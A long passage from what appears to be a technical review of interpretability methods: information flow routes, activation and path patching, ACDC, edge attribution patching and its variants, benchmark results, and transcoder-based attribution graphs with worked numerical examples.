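Ferrando and Voita checked their method against two circuits that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small by patching. One was for indirect object identification, and the other was for a "greater-than" task, in which the model must complete an event's end date so that it falls after the start date. For each attention head, they counted how often at least one of its lines remained after applying a threshold of 0.03.

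On both tasks, the heads in the circuits found by patching were among the most frequently active. The match is shown in plots without an overlap score, so it is hard to say how many heads a user would miss by relying on the routes alone. But finding these heads through the routes required no contrasting prompts, whereas earlier work had needed a long series of interventions.

The routes also included several heads that were active on nearly every name sentence but absent from the patching circuit. Ferrando and Voita repeated the count on sentences with three different names, which have no repetition to detect. The extra heads were just as active on these sentences, so comparing the two sets removed them. Ferrando and Voita conclude that these heads are important for prediction in general and not for this task. This is plausible, since patching does not detect work that both prompts require.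 But a head that adds a long vector no later component uses would also be just as active on every sentence. Ablating the extra heads would distinguish the two explanations.

Another weakness of the comparison is that it counts how often a head is active but doesn't measure what information the head carries. Heads that attend to the previous token were equally active with and without a repeated name, and Ferrando and Voita take this to mean that these heads aren't specific to the task. But the heads could still be passing on different information in the two cases, and the model might need that difference to get the answer right.

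Ferrando and Voita use the greater-than task to argue that patching is fragile. The original researchers had compared normal start years with years ending in "01". In the routes, the heads that matter for the task were still active when the year ended in "01", which Ferrando and Voita think makes sense because the model still has to avoid "00". Those heads became less important when the start year ended in "00". The choice of contrast matters, including for comparisons between routes. But the result doesn't show that patching gave the wrong answer for "01". Patching measures whether a change in a head's output affects the prediction. A head can be active in both runs and still produce outputs different enough to change the prediction.

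The method's clearest advantage is speed. Ferrando and Voita report that it processed 50 examples of the name task in 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, the patching algorithm of Conmy and colleagues. They round this 96-fold difference to 100. They took the 8 minutes from the ACDC paper instead of timing it themselves, so differences in hardware may account for some of the gap. ACDC also produces one graph for the whole task, while their method produces one for each prediction. Methods that estimate patching effects from gradients would be closer in speed, since they avoid testing every edge separately.

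The method needs so little compute that it makes new kinds of research practical. Ferrando and Voita scored every head and MLP block in Llama 2-7B on 1,000 ordinary sentences, without templates. By comparing these scores with scores on separate sets of code, arithmetic and text in several languages, they found heads that specialise in code, arithmetic or languages other than English. Within the ordinary sentences, the scores at a position depended more on the current token than on the next one. The pattern of scores identified the part of speech fairly accurately for function words such as prepositions, but the patterns for nouns, verbs and other content words overlapped much more. The first fragment of a word also had a clearly different pattern from its later fragments.

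Ferrando and Voita point out that the routes also avoid a problem with ablation and patching. When researchers disable a component, later ones sometimes compensate, which makes the disabled component look less important than it was. This effect, called self-repair, doesn't distort the routes because drawing them changes nothing in the model. For the same reason, the routes can't show whether the model would still have worked without the component.

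### What both pictures leave out

Both tools treat the attention weights as fixed numbers, so they show where a head attended but not why. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task includes heads that steer later heads away from the repeated name. A flow diagram can show a later head copying from "Mary" to the end of the sentence without showing that it would have copied from "John" if an earlier head had not changed its query. The earlier head may still appear, because it also writes into the stream at the last position. But its line looks like any other, and the line's thickness reflects how much the head wrote there, not how much it changed the later head's attention.

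Updates that cancel each other are also a problem. Suppose the stream is (3, 1), attention adds (0, 2), and the MLP block then adds (0, −2), so the layer leaves the stream unchanged. Information flow routes give the attention update an importance of 1/3 and the MLP update 0, so the diagram shows the addition but not its removal. InTraVisTo shows both, with 39% of the flow through attention and 32% through the MLP block, and a reader would reasonably conclude that the layer changed the stream substantially. If the updates were (0, 5) and (0, −5), the formula for information flow routes would fail at the MLP step, because both proximities would be zero and the importance would be zero divided by zero.

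InTraVisTo handles cancellation between two heads in the same layer better than the routes do. It measures the length of the heads' combined output, so the attention band has no width if they cancel exactly. The routes score each head's vector separately, so they can keep the head that agrees with the total and drop the one that opposes it.

Finally, neither tool measures the effect on the output. They account for the final stream as a whole vector, but which token the model outputs may depend on a small part of that vector. In InTraVisTo's example, where a model reverses a string of digits incorrectly, the MLP block whose update decodes as the missing digit carried only 1.7% of the flow.

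Both tools can also make the opposite error, crediting an update that has no effect on the logits. *READ* (2026), which analyses a video model, points out that the final normalisation discards the stream's length, so an update that only rescales the stream can't change any logit. If the last MLP block in a language model doubled the stream by adding a copy of it, both tools would still give that block exactly half of the credit. Doubling the stream earlier in the model would affect the logits, because every later update would be smaller in comparison. Multiplying an update by the unembedding matrix, the usual way to attribute logits, doesn't prevent the error. In the video model, *READ* found that 32–44% of the direction used to read out a logit lay along the stream, where changes have no effect.

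This makes one of Ferrando and Voita's results hard to interpret. The last MLP block in Llama 2-7B had a very high importance, and they infer that it changes the representation considerably just before the prediction. It may do so, but the score would be high whether the block reordered the candidate tokens or mostly lengthened the vector. A user of the LM Transparency Tool can partly check which it did by looking at the words the block promotes and suppresses, and comparing the top tokens in the stream before and after it.

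## Drawing edges between attention heads and MLP blocks by intervention

Unlike a flow diagram, a component graph made by intervention starts from the model's answer. Each edge connects two attention heads or MLP blocks, and its weight is the change in the answer when the analyst replaces what passes along that edge. The procedure is:

1. Choose a task, meaning a kind of prompt that the model reliably completes in a recognisable way.
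2. Write pairs of prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt changes or removes something the behaviour depends on.
3. Choose a number that measures how well the model does the task.
4. Score every edge by how much that number changes when the edge carries its value from the other prompt.
5. Discard the edges that score below a threshold.
6. Draw the rest, usually with thicker lines for higher scores.

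Software handles the last three steps. The first three are up to the analyst, and they affect the drawing at least as much.

### Writing the prompts and choosing the measure

A corrupted prompt should differ from the clean one only in what the analyst wants to trace. For example, GPT-style models complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that track the language. The two prompts normally need the same number of tokens, so that every position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

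Adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words avoids the need for a second prompt, but it can break the model in misleading ways. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with swapping in a similar word and recommended swapping. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the MLP blocks around layer 16 two to five times as high as the peak from word swaps. On the Mary and John task, noise made head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. The noise had largely destroyed the head's usual attention pattern.

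They also recommend the logit difference (LD) as the measure, scaled so that 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

The probability of the right answer is a worse choice than the logit difference because it can't fall below zero. If it is already 2% in the corrupted run, a head that works against the right answer can lower it by at most two percentage points. Using word swaps, Zhang and Nanda detected both of the best-known heads of this kind with the logit difference, but only one with probability.

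Another option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution $P$ with the altered one $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where $t$ runs over the vocabulary. It needs no list of right and wrong answers, but it also responds to changes that have nothing to do with the task.

### Path patching

Replacing a head's whole output affects everything after it, so the result combines the head's direct and indirect effects. Path patching limits the change to one route. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used it to find the circuit GPT-2 small uses to predict an event's end year. A typical clean prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the corrupted prompts replaced the start year's last two digits with "01".

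To test the direct path from MLP 10 to the output, they needed MLP 10's output from both runs, $z$ and $z'$. The final stream $x$ is a sum, so patching this path means exchanging one term:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; x - z + z'$$

Layer 11 still receives the clean $z$, so any change in the prediction must come from the direct path. To test a longer path, such as from layer 10's attention through MLP 10 to the output, the analyst recomputes MLP 10 with only the attention term corrupted and passes the result only to the output.

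Hanna and colleagues scored the model by the total probability it gave to years after the start year minus the total it gave to other years. The full model scored 81.7%. They first patched the direct path from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks to the output, and found that MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 mattered most. Working backwards from MLP 11, they then looked for components that acted through those MLP blocks and added six more heads from layers 5 to 8. The heads in the circuit attend to the start year and carry it to the end of the sentence, where MLPs 9 and 10 raise the probability of later years. When everything outside the circuit received the corrupted prompt, the score was still 72.7%. When the circuit received the corrupted prompt and the rest of the model received the clean one, the score fell to −36.6%, so most of the probability on years went to those that were not after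 the start year.

Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look identical when the analyst patches whole components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe one in which component A affects the output only through component B, and another in which A affects the output directly while B reads from A and boosts or dampens the result. Only the second has a direct edge from A to the output.

### Does the contrast make the result subjective?

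Ferrando and Voita argue that patching results are subjective because they depend on a template that a person chose. Their evidence comes from the greater-than task, where the known circuit's heads looked unimportant in their flow routes when the contrast year ended in "01" but not when it ended in "00".

But Hanna and colleagues found those heads by patching with "01", which tests what a head's output contains, not how active the head is. A head that carries "32" in the clean run carries "01" in the corrupted run, and patching its corrupted output into the clean run raises the probability of the years from 02 to 32, which are wrong.

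The "00" contrast has its own problem in GPT-2. Hanna and colleagues excluded years like 1700 because GPT-2's tokeniser always encodes "1700" as a single token, never as "17" followed by "00". A "00" prompt is therefore either one token shorter than the clean prompt or contains a token sequence that did not occur in training. The heads may have become less active because the input was unusual, rather than because the model had stopped comparing years.

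Ferrando and Voita are right that the drawing depends on a human choice, and that choice also isolates the task. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds the parts that distinguish the two politicians, and leaves out the parts that recognise a question about political leaders or prepare to name a country. An analyst interested in those parts needs a different contrast. Ferrando and Voita themselves relied on a contrast when they used three-name sentences to remove general-purpose heads from their routes. A component graph therefore shows the parts that matter to the difference between two prompts, and a published drawing that doesn't give the corrupted prompt is hard to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small changes to the prompt when looking for a circuit, and using prompts that vary everything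 the hypothesis covers when checking one.

### Replacing a value with zero, an average or another prompt's value

The same edge can look important or irrelevant depending on which value replaces the original activation. For example, a component might write 11 along some direction on the clean prompt, 9 on the corrupted prompt, and 10 on average across the dataset.

| Type of ablation | Replacement | Change in what later components read |
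|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −11 |
| Mean | 10 | −1 |
| Resampled | 9 | −2 |

Zero ablation removes the constant part of a component's output as well as the part that varies between prompts. Later layers may rely on that constant for every prompt, so a large effect doesn't show that the component does anything specific to the task. Mean ablation keeps the constant, but the average may be a value the component never produces. For example, a head that writes +1 for one name order and −1 for the other has an average of 0. Resampled ablation uses a value the component produced on another prompt, but it will show no effect for a component that does the same essential work on both prompts.

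Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling because more interpretability projects have used it. They also cite an argument from Chan and colleagues' *Causal scrubbing* (2022) that zeros and averages take the activations too far from anything the model could produce. Resampling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a run that mixes values from two prompts is also unnatural. Zeros worked better when Conmy and colleagues tested their algorithm on two tiny transformers with known circuits, made with tracr, a program that compiles a known algorithm into a model's weights. The algorithm did poorly with corrupted prompts, but with zeros it recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold. One possible reason is that zero means "no information" in a compiled model but may not in a trained one.

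The safest approach is to try more than one ablation method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used zero ablation to study circuits in five models, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

### ACDC's pruning loop

ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, automates the search for edges. It starts with the full graph $G$ and a working copy $H$, and visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the edge's value with the one from the corrupted prompt, and checks whether

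$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

where $H \setminus e$ is the working copy without edge $e$. If the divergence rises by less than the threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it puts the edge back. What remains at the end is the circuit.

The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. With $\tau = 0.01$, a hundred removals that each add 0.009 all pass, but together they raise the divergence by 0.9. The final graph therefore needs its own check against the full model.

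Each test also depends on which edges ACDC has already removed, so the order of testing can matter. Conmy and colleagues saw it affect the results in one case. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that when several edges could do the same job, greedy pruning keeps only some of them, and small differences in the prompts can change which ones.

ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. If the measure is the logit difference, removing such a head looks like an improvement, and ACDC recovered none of these heads on the names task. With the KL divergence, any change counts as damage, but ACDC still kept these heads only at very small thresholds.

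### One mechanism, several drawings

The direction of patching can reverse the result, even with the same prompts and measure. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two units, A and B, that feed one output. Both units equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The output is $\min(A + B, 1)$ if either unit is enough, and $\max(A + B - 1, 0)$ if both are necessary. Either way, the output is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

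| Test | A | B | Output if either is enough | Output if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupt A in the clean run | 0 | 1 | 1 (no effect) | 0 (full effect) |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore A in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 1 (full effect) | 0 (no effect) |

The results for B are the same. If either unit is enough, an analyst who corrupts one edge at a time will draw neither edge, and one who restores one edge at a time will draw both. If both units are necessary, corrupting will lead the analyst to draw both edges, and restoring will lead them to draw neither. When either unit is enough, ACDC would draw only the edge it tests second. If it starts with A, it removes that edge because B is still enough, and then has to keep the edge from B.

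Real models contain both arrangements. Self-repair resembles the either-or case. On the names task, backup heads partly take over when a researcher ablates one of the heads that normally copy the right name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% for how much of the lost effect is replaced, so a head that adds 1 to a logit would appear under ablation to add only 0.3.

An attention head followed by a neuron that depends on its output is closer to the other case. In another of the paper's made-up examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Corrupting parts of the clean run identifies the head, the neuron and both words. Restoring parts of the corrupted run identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head still leaves the neuron without "Peace", while restoring the neuron's output is enough by itself because it already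 reflects the head's contribution.

Corrupting parts of a clean run therefore shows which ones are necessary, while restoring parts of a corrupted run shows which are sufficient. Doing both is the simplest way to avoid drawing only half of a mechanism. Corrupting A and B together would also reveal cases where either one is enough, but testing every pair of edges in GPT-2 small would take about 528 million runs.

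### Estimating every edge from gradients

Even testing edges individually is slow in larger models. Llama-3.2-1B has 386,713 edges, and each needs at least one run per prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$s(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, $x_v$ is the input to $v$, and $L$ is the measure, such as the logit difference. The gradient gives the change in $L$ for a very small change in $v$'s input, and the formula assumes that this rate holds all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one. A positive score means the edge helps.

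Because the difference depends only on the sender and the gradient only on the receiver, 157 differences and 445 gradients are enough to score all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Computing them takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* presents the underlying idea as a way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous methods to test.

The shortcut fails when a unit is saturated, meaning that small changes in its input don't change its output. Take a unit whose output is $\min(x, 1)$, with an input of 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the slope at $x = 3$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 3 × 0 = 0.

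Attention weights saturate too. The slope of a softmax weight $a$ with respect to its input is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a weight of 0.99. A head that attends strongly to one token can therefore seem unaffected by the components that make it attend to that token.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over $m$ points between the two prompts:

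$$s(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\right|_{t' + \frac{k}{m}(t - t')}$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. Another version interpolates between the clean and corrupted activations instead of the embeddings. With five steps, the unit's input takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, and only 0.6 is on the slope.

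| Method | Calculation | Estimated effect (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP, gradient at the clean prompt | 3 × 0 | 0 |
| EAP, gradient at the corrupted prompt | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 3 × 1/5 | 0.6 |
| EAP-IG, 10 steps | 3 × 3/10 | 0.9 |
| RelP | 3 × 1/3 | 1 |

When the software takes only one gradient, it matters which prompt it uses. With one step, the formula in *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) uses the clean prompt, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that one variant in a standard benchmark's code uses the corrupted prompt.

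*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that, on a subject-verb agreement task, a 250-edge circuit chosen by EAP reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, while circuits of the same size chosen by EAP-IG and exact patching did well. The EAP circuit probably did poorly because it lacked a single edge, the one from the input to MLP 0.

Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass. It replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules meant to conserve the total credit as it passes back through each layer. A typical rule treats a unit's output as proportional to its input. The unit in the example turns 3 into 1, so the rule uses a slope of 1/3 and gets the right result. But if the corrupted input were 1.5, the unit would still output 1, so the true effect would be zero, while RelP would estimate 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5. EAP-IG would correctly give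 zero, because the slope is zero from 1.5 to 3.

These differences aren't confined to toy examples, and EAP-IG and RelP often select quite different circuits for the same task.

Integrated gradients give a different result on the two-unit example from any of the patching tests. As both units rise together from 0 to 1, the slope of the either-or output with respect to each unit is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. For the output that needs both units, the slope is 0 and then 1. The slope averages 0.5 in both cases, so every edge scores 0.5. EAP-IG therefore draws every edge that matters here, but its diagram can't show whether the output needs both units or only one.

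### From scores to a drawing

The simplest way to select edges is to keep the N strongest or all those above a threshold. This can leave disconnected fragments, such as a strong edge into a head that has no remaining path to the output. Another method avoids this by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the strongest edge whose receiving node is already in the graph, so that every edge is on a path to the output.

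The analyst also has to choose between ranking edges by raw score and by absolute value. Ranking by raw score leaves out edges with negative scores, which work against the right answer, so the resulting circuit may favour that answer more strongly than the model does. Ranking by absolute value keeps these edges, which is better for explaining what the model does.

Wu and Barez point out that the effect of corrupting two edges together can differ from the sum of their separate effects, which single-edge scores don't capture. They also found that scores from a single prompt are much noisier than averages over many prompts. With 1,000 edges of GPT-2 small, a circuit based on the whole names dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while circuits based on individual prompts recovered less than half on average. On astronomy exam questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EAP-IG needed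 about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the total, to beat a random selection. Wu and Barez found much smaller circuits by scoring several paraphrases of a question and keeping the circuit that worked best on the original. On general-knowledge questions, this recovered about 60% of the model's behaviour with 1.3% of the edges.

### Which methods lead on the benchmarks

The main comparison is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which covers four models and tasks such as the names task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It asks each method for circuits of different sizes and measures their faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour:

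$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit with everything else corrupted, $N$ the full model, and $\varnothing$ the model with every edge corrupted. MIB's CPR score is the area under this curve as the circuit grows. Higher is better, and a high score means that the circuit does the task well, possibly better than the full model. Its CMD score is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, since a low score means that the circuit's performance is close to the full model's.

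Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report these CPR scores on hidden test prompts:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG (embeddings) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Average of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

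EAP-IG beat exact patching in both Qwen columns, even though it is meant to approximate it. The two-unit example suggests why. Exact patching measures each edge's effect with all the others intact, so it can miss edges that have backups. EAP-IG also takes gradients at points where the whole input is partly corrupted, and the effects of some of those edges are visible there.

Another team in the shared task did especially well on CMD by discarding edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. The choice of ablation also made a large difference. On the names task in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with values from the corrupted prompt and 0.29 with average values. But MIB also replaces activations in the rest of the model with values from the corrupted prompt, which gives an advantage to methods that do the same.

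By September 2026, a learned method called MAttr led the MIB leaderboard. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CPR of 5.6 for MAttr, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr gives every edge an adjustable score. At each training step it picks a random circuit size $k$ and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$. Each edge then carries a mixture of its own value and its corrupted value, set by its weight, and gradient descent adjusts the scores to preserve the clean answer. Because $k$ keeps changing, the scores give a single ranking that works for circuits of any size. The scores also reflect combined effects, since MAttr learns them while many other edges are partly corrupted.

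This lead is weak evidence about diagrams small enough to read. CPR measures circuit size on a linear scale, so circuits with up to 1% of the edges, or 325 edges in GPT-2 small, make up only about 1% of the range it covers. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also point out that faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can hide poor ones at others. They propose a second score that uses a logarithmic scale and counts how often the circuit still favours the right answer. On that score, MAttr was ahead of integrated gradients for some kinds of node and slightly behind for others.

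For a small diagram, EAP-IG is therefore still a reasonable default. RelP is an alternative that takes less compute, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that it worked well for edges between heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1. With any of these methods, the edges of MLP blocks warrant the most doubt. When Arora and colleagues compared rankings of whole components, MAttr and the weaker gradient methods gave largely similar rankings for attention heads but clearly different ones for MLP blocks.

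## Drawing graphs of features instead of whole components

A component graph can show that MLP 9 of GPT-2 small helps raise the probability of later years, but not how, because the whole block is one node. The obvious way to see inside it is to draw its neurons, the hidden units whose outputs add up to the block's output. For several years most researchers thought this would not work, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known neuron of this kind, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so must spread each concept over many of them.

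If that is right, the units worth drawing are directions that span multiple neurons. A sparse autoencoder finds these directions by learning a large dictionary of features and rewriting a single vector as a sum of a few of them. This shows what is in the residual stream before and after an MLP block, but not how the block turned one into the other. Transcoders, another kind of dictionary, are used to capture that step.

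### Transcoders

A transcoder is a stand-in for an MLP block. It reads the same input and learns to predict the same output, but it does so through a much larger set of features, very few of which are active on any one token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

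$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU keeps a value if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty on active features.

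A cross-layer transcoder shortens the graph because each feature can write to many layers. In many models the residual stream vector gets longer from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying information or later additions will obscure it. With a separate transcoder for each layer, each amplification adds a node. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph collapsed them into features in layer 1, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

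The shorter graph hides an interaction between features. The Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other through the layers. If the model itself works this way, the shorter graph is less accurate than the longer one.

Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest dictionaries averaged 88 active features per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku. Training the dictionaries takes most of the compute. They estimate that training 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, and 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B about 3,844 hours.

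When the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model replaced all of its MLP blocks, the stand-in's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test left out easy tokens, using only ones that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text could well be higher. Still, a stand-in that differs from the original this often needs a correction before researchers can draw conclusions from it.

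### Freezing the model on one prompt

To correct this, the software builds a new replacement model for each prompt. It runs the original model once and records the attention weights, the normalisation scales, and the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction of it. It then treats all three as constants. The replacement reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly, but only because the recorded differences make up for the transcoder's errors, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

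A better test is to disturb both and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but became less similar over further layers.

With these parts frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold, which makes the edges easy to define. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

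$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route from the vectors that the source writes to the vector that the target reads with. A route can run straight along the stream or through attention heads at their frozen weights.

Suppose a "Digital" feature has an activation of 4 and writes (1, 0.5) for each unit of activation. A head attends to its position with weight 0.5 and swaps the two numbers, giving (0.5, 1). A "say D" feature at the end of the prompt reads with the vector (0.6, 0.8). Then

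$$w = 0.5 \times (0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 1) = 0.55, \qquad A = 4 \times 0.55 = 2.2$$

The target's other inputs work the same way, and together they add up to its value before the threshold:

| Source | Edge into "say D" | Share of input, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|
| "Digital" feature | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| A feature that inhibits it | −0.4 | 0.10 |
| Embedding of the current token | 0.4 | 0.10 |
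| Error node | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 3.2 | 1.00 |

The *error node* in the table is the recorded difference between an MLP block's real output and the transcoder's approximation of it. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards stops when it reaches one. A large error node means that the model did something the dictionary has no features for, not that the model made a mistake.

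Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

One backward pass finds all the edges into one target, so the number of passes needed for a graph grows with the number of active features. At 88 features per token, a 20-token prompt in the 18-layer model has about 1,760 active features and needs roughly as many passes. To save time, the software can start from the output and compute edges only for the features that seem most influential so far. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues limited their evaluation to 260 prompts because of the computation required.

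### Pruning and grouping

A graph of a short prompt can have millions of edges, so pruning matters at least as much here as in a component graph. The method takes the size of every edge, ignoring its sign, and scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, as in the last column of the table. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, by paths of any length, is

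$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

If "say D" supplies 0.4 of the input to the output node, the "Digital" feature has an influence of 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 through it, and the error node has 0.10. Multiplying along the path avoids the problem that information flow routes have with chains of weak edges. But because the calculation ignores signs, inputs of +5 and −5 both count as influential even though they cancel.

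The default settings keep the top-ranked nodes that together account for 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for 98% of the influence remaining after that step. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of the node threshold on the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Completeness in this table is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that come from nodes still in the graph, not from errors or pruned nodes.

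| Node setting | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues chose the default settings by hand and call them arbitrary, so an important graph is worth drawing at two settings to see whether the path of interest appears in both.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the last step is to group them. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features feed the same later features, so the analysts merged them into one labelled box, a *supernode*. The finished diagram has three main paths, which each run from a word to features for saying its first letter and meet at "say DAG".

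Researchers group the features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, by the vectors they write or by their connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed, partly because large dictionaries split concepts very finely. In a set of twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve, so a box labelled "say during" would have to contain different features for different prompts.

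The completeness scores apply to the pruned graph, not to the simplified boxes-and-arrows figures. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't score those figures because they omit necessary but dull features such as "this is a math problem".

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the model's answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that switch off when it recognises a name, so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show them. The researchers found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at every feature active on either.

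### Explaining where a head looked

The most serious gap in attribution graphs, which flow diagrams share, comes from freezing the attention weights. In one prompt, the first sentence mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and the second breaks off just after the word "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku follows with "Sally". The graph correctly shows a strong edge from "Sally" in the first sentence to "Sally" in the output, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, without showing how the model identified B as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this makes their graphs essentially useless.

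Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this with *query-key attributions*. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is a product of the two residual streams, $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. If each stream is a sum of features, the product expands into one term for every pair:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(f_i^\top W_{QK}\, f_j\right) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

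where the $f$ are feature vectors, $a_i$ the activations at the position that is looking and $b_j$ those at the position it looks at. With made-up numbers for the "Sally" prompt, and activations in brackets:

| At the second "Aunt" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | "Any first name" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "An aunt's name comes next" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
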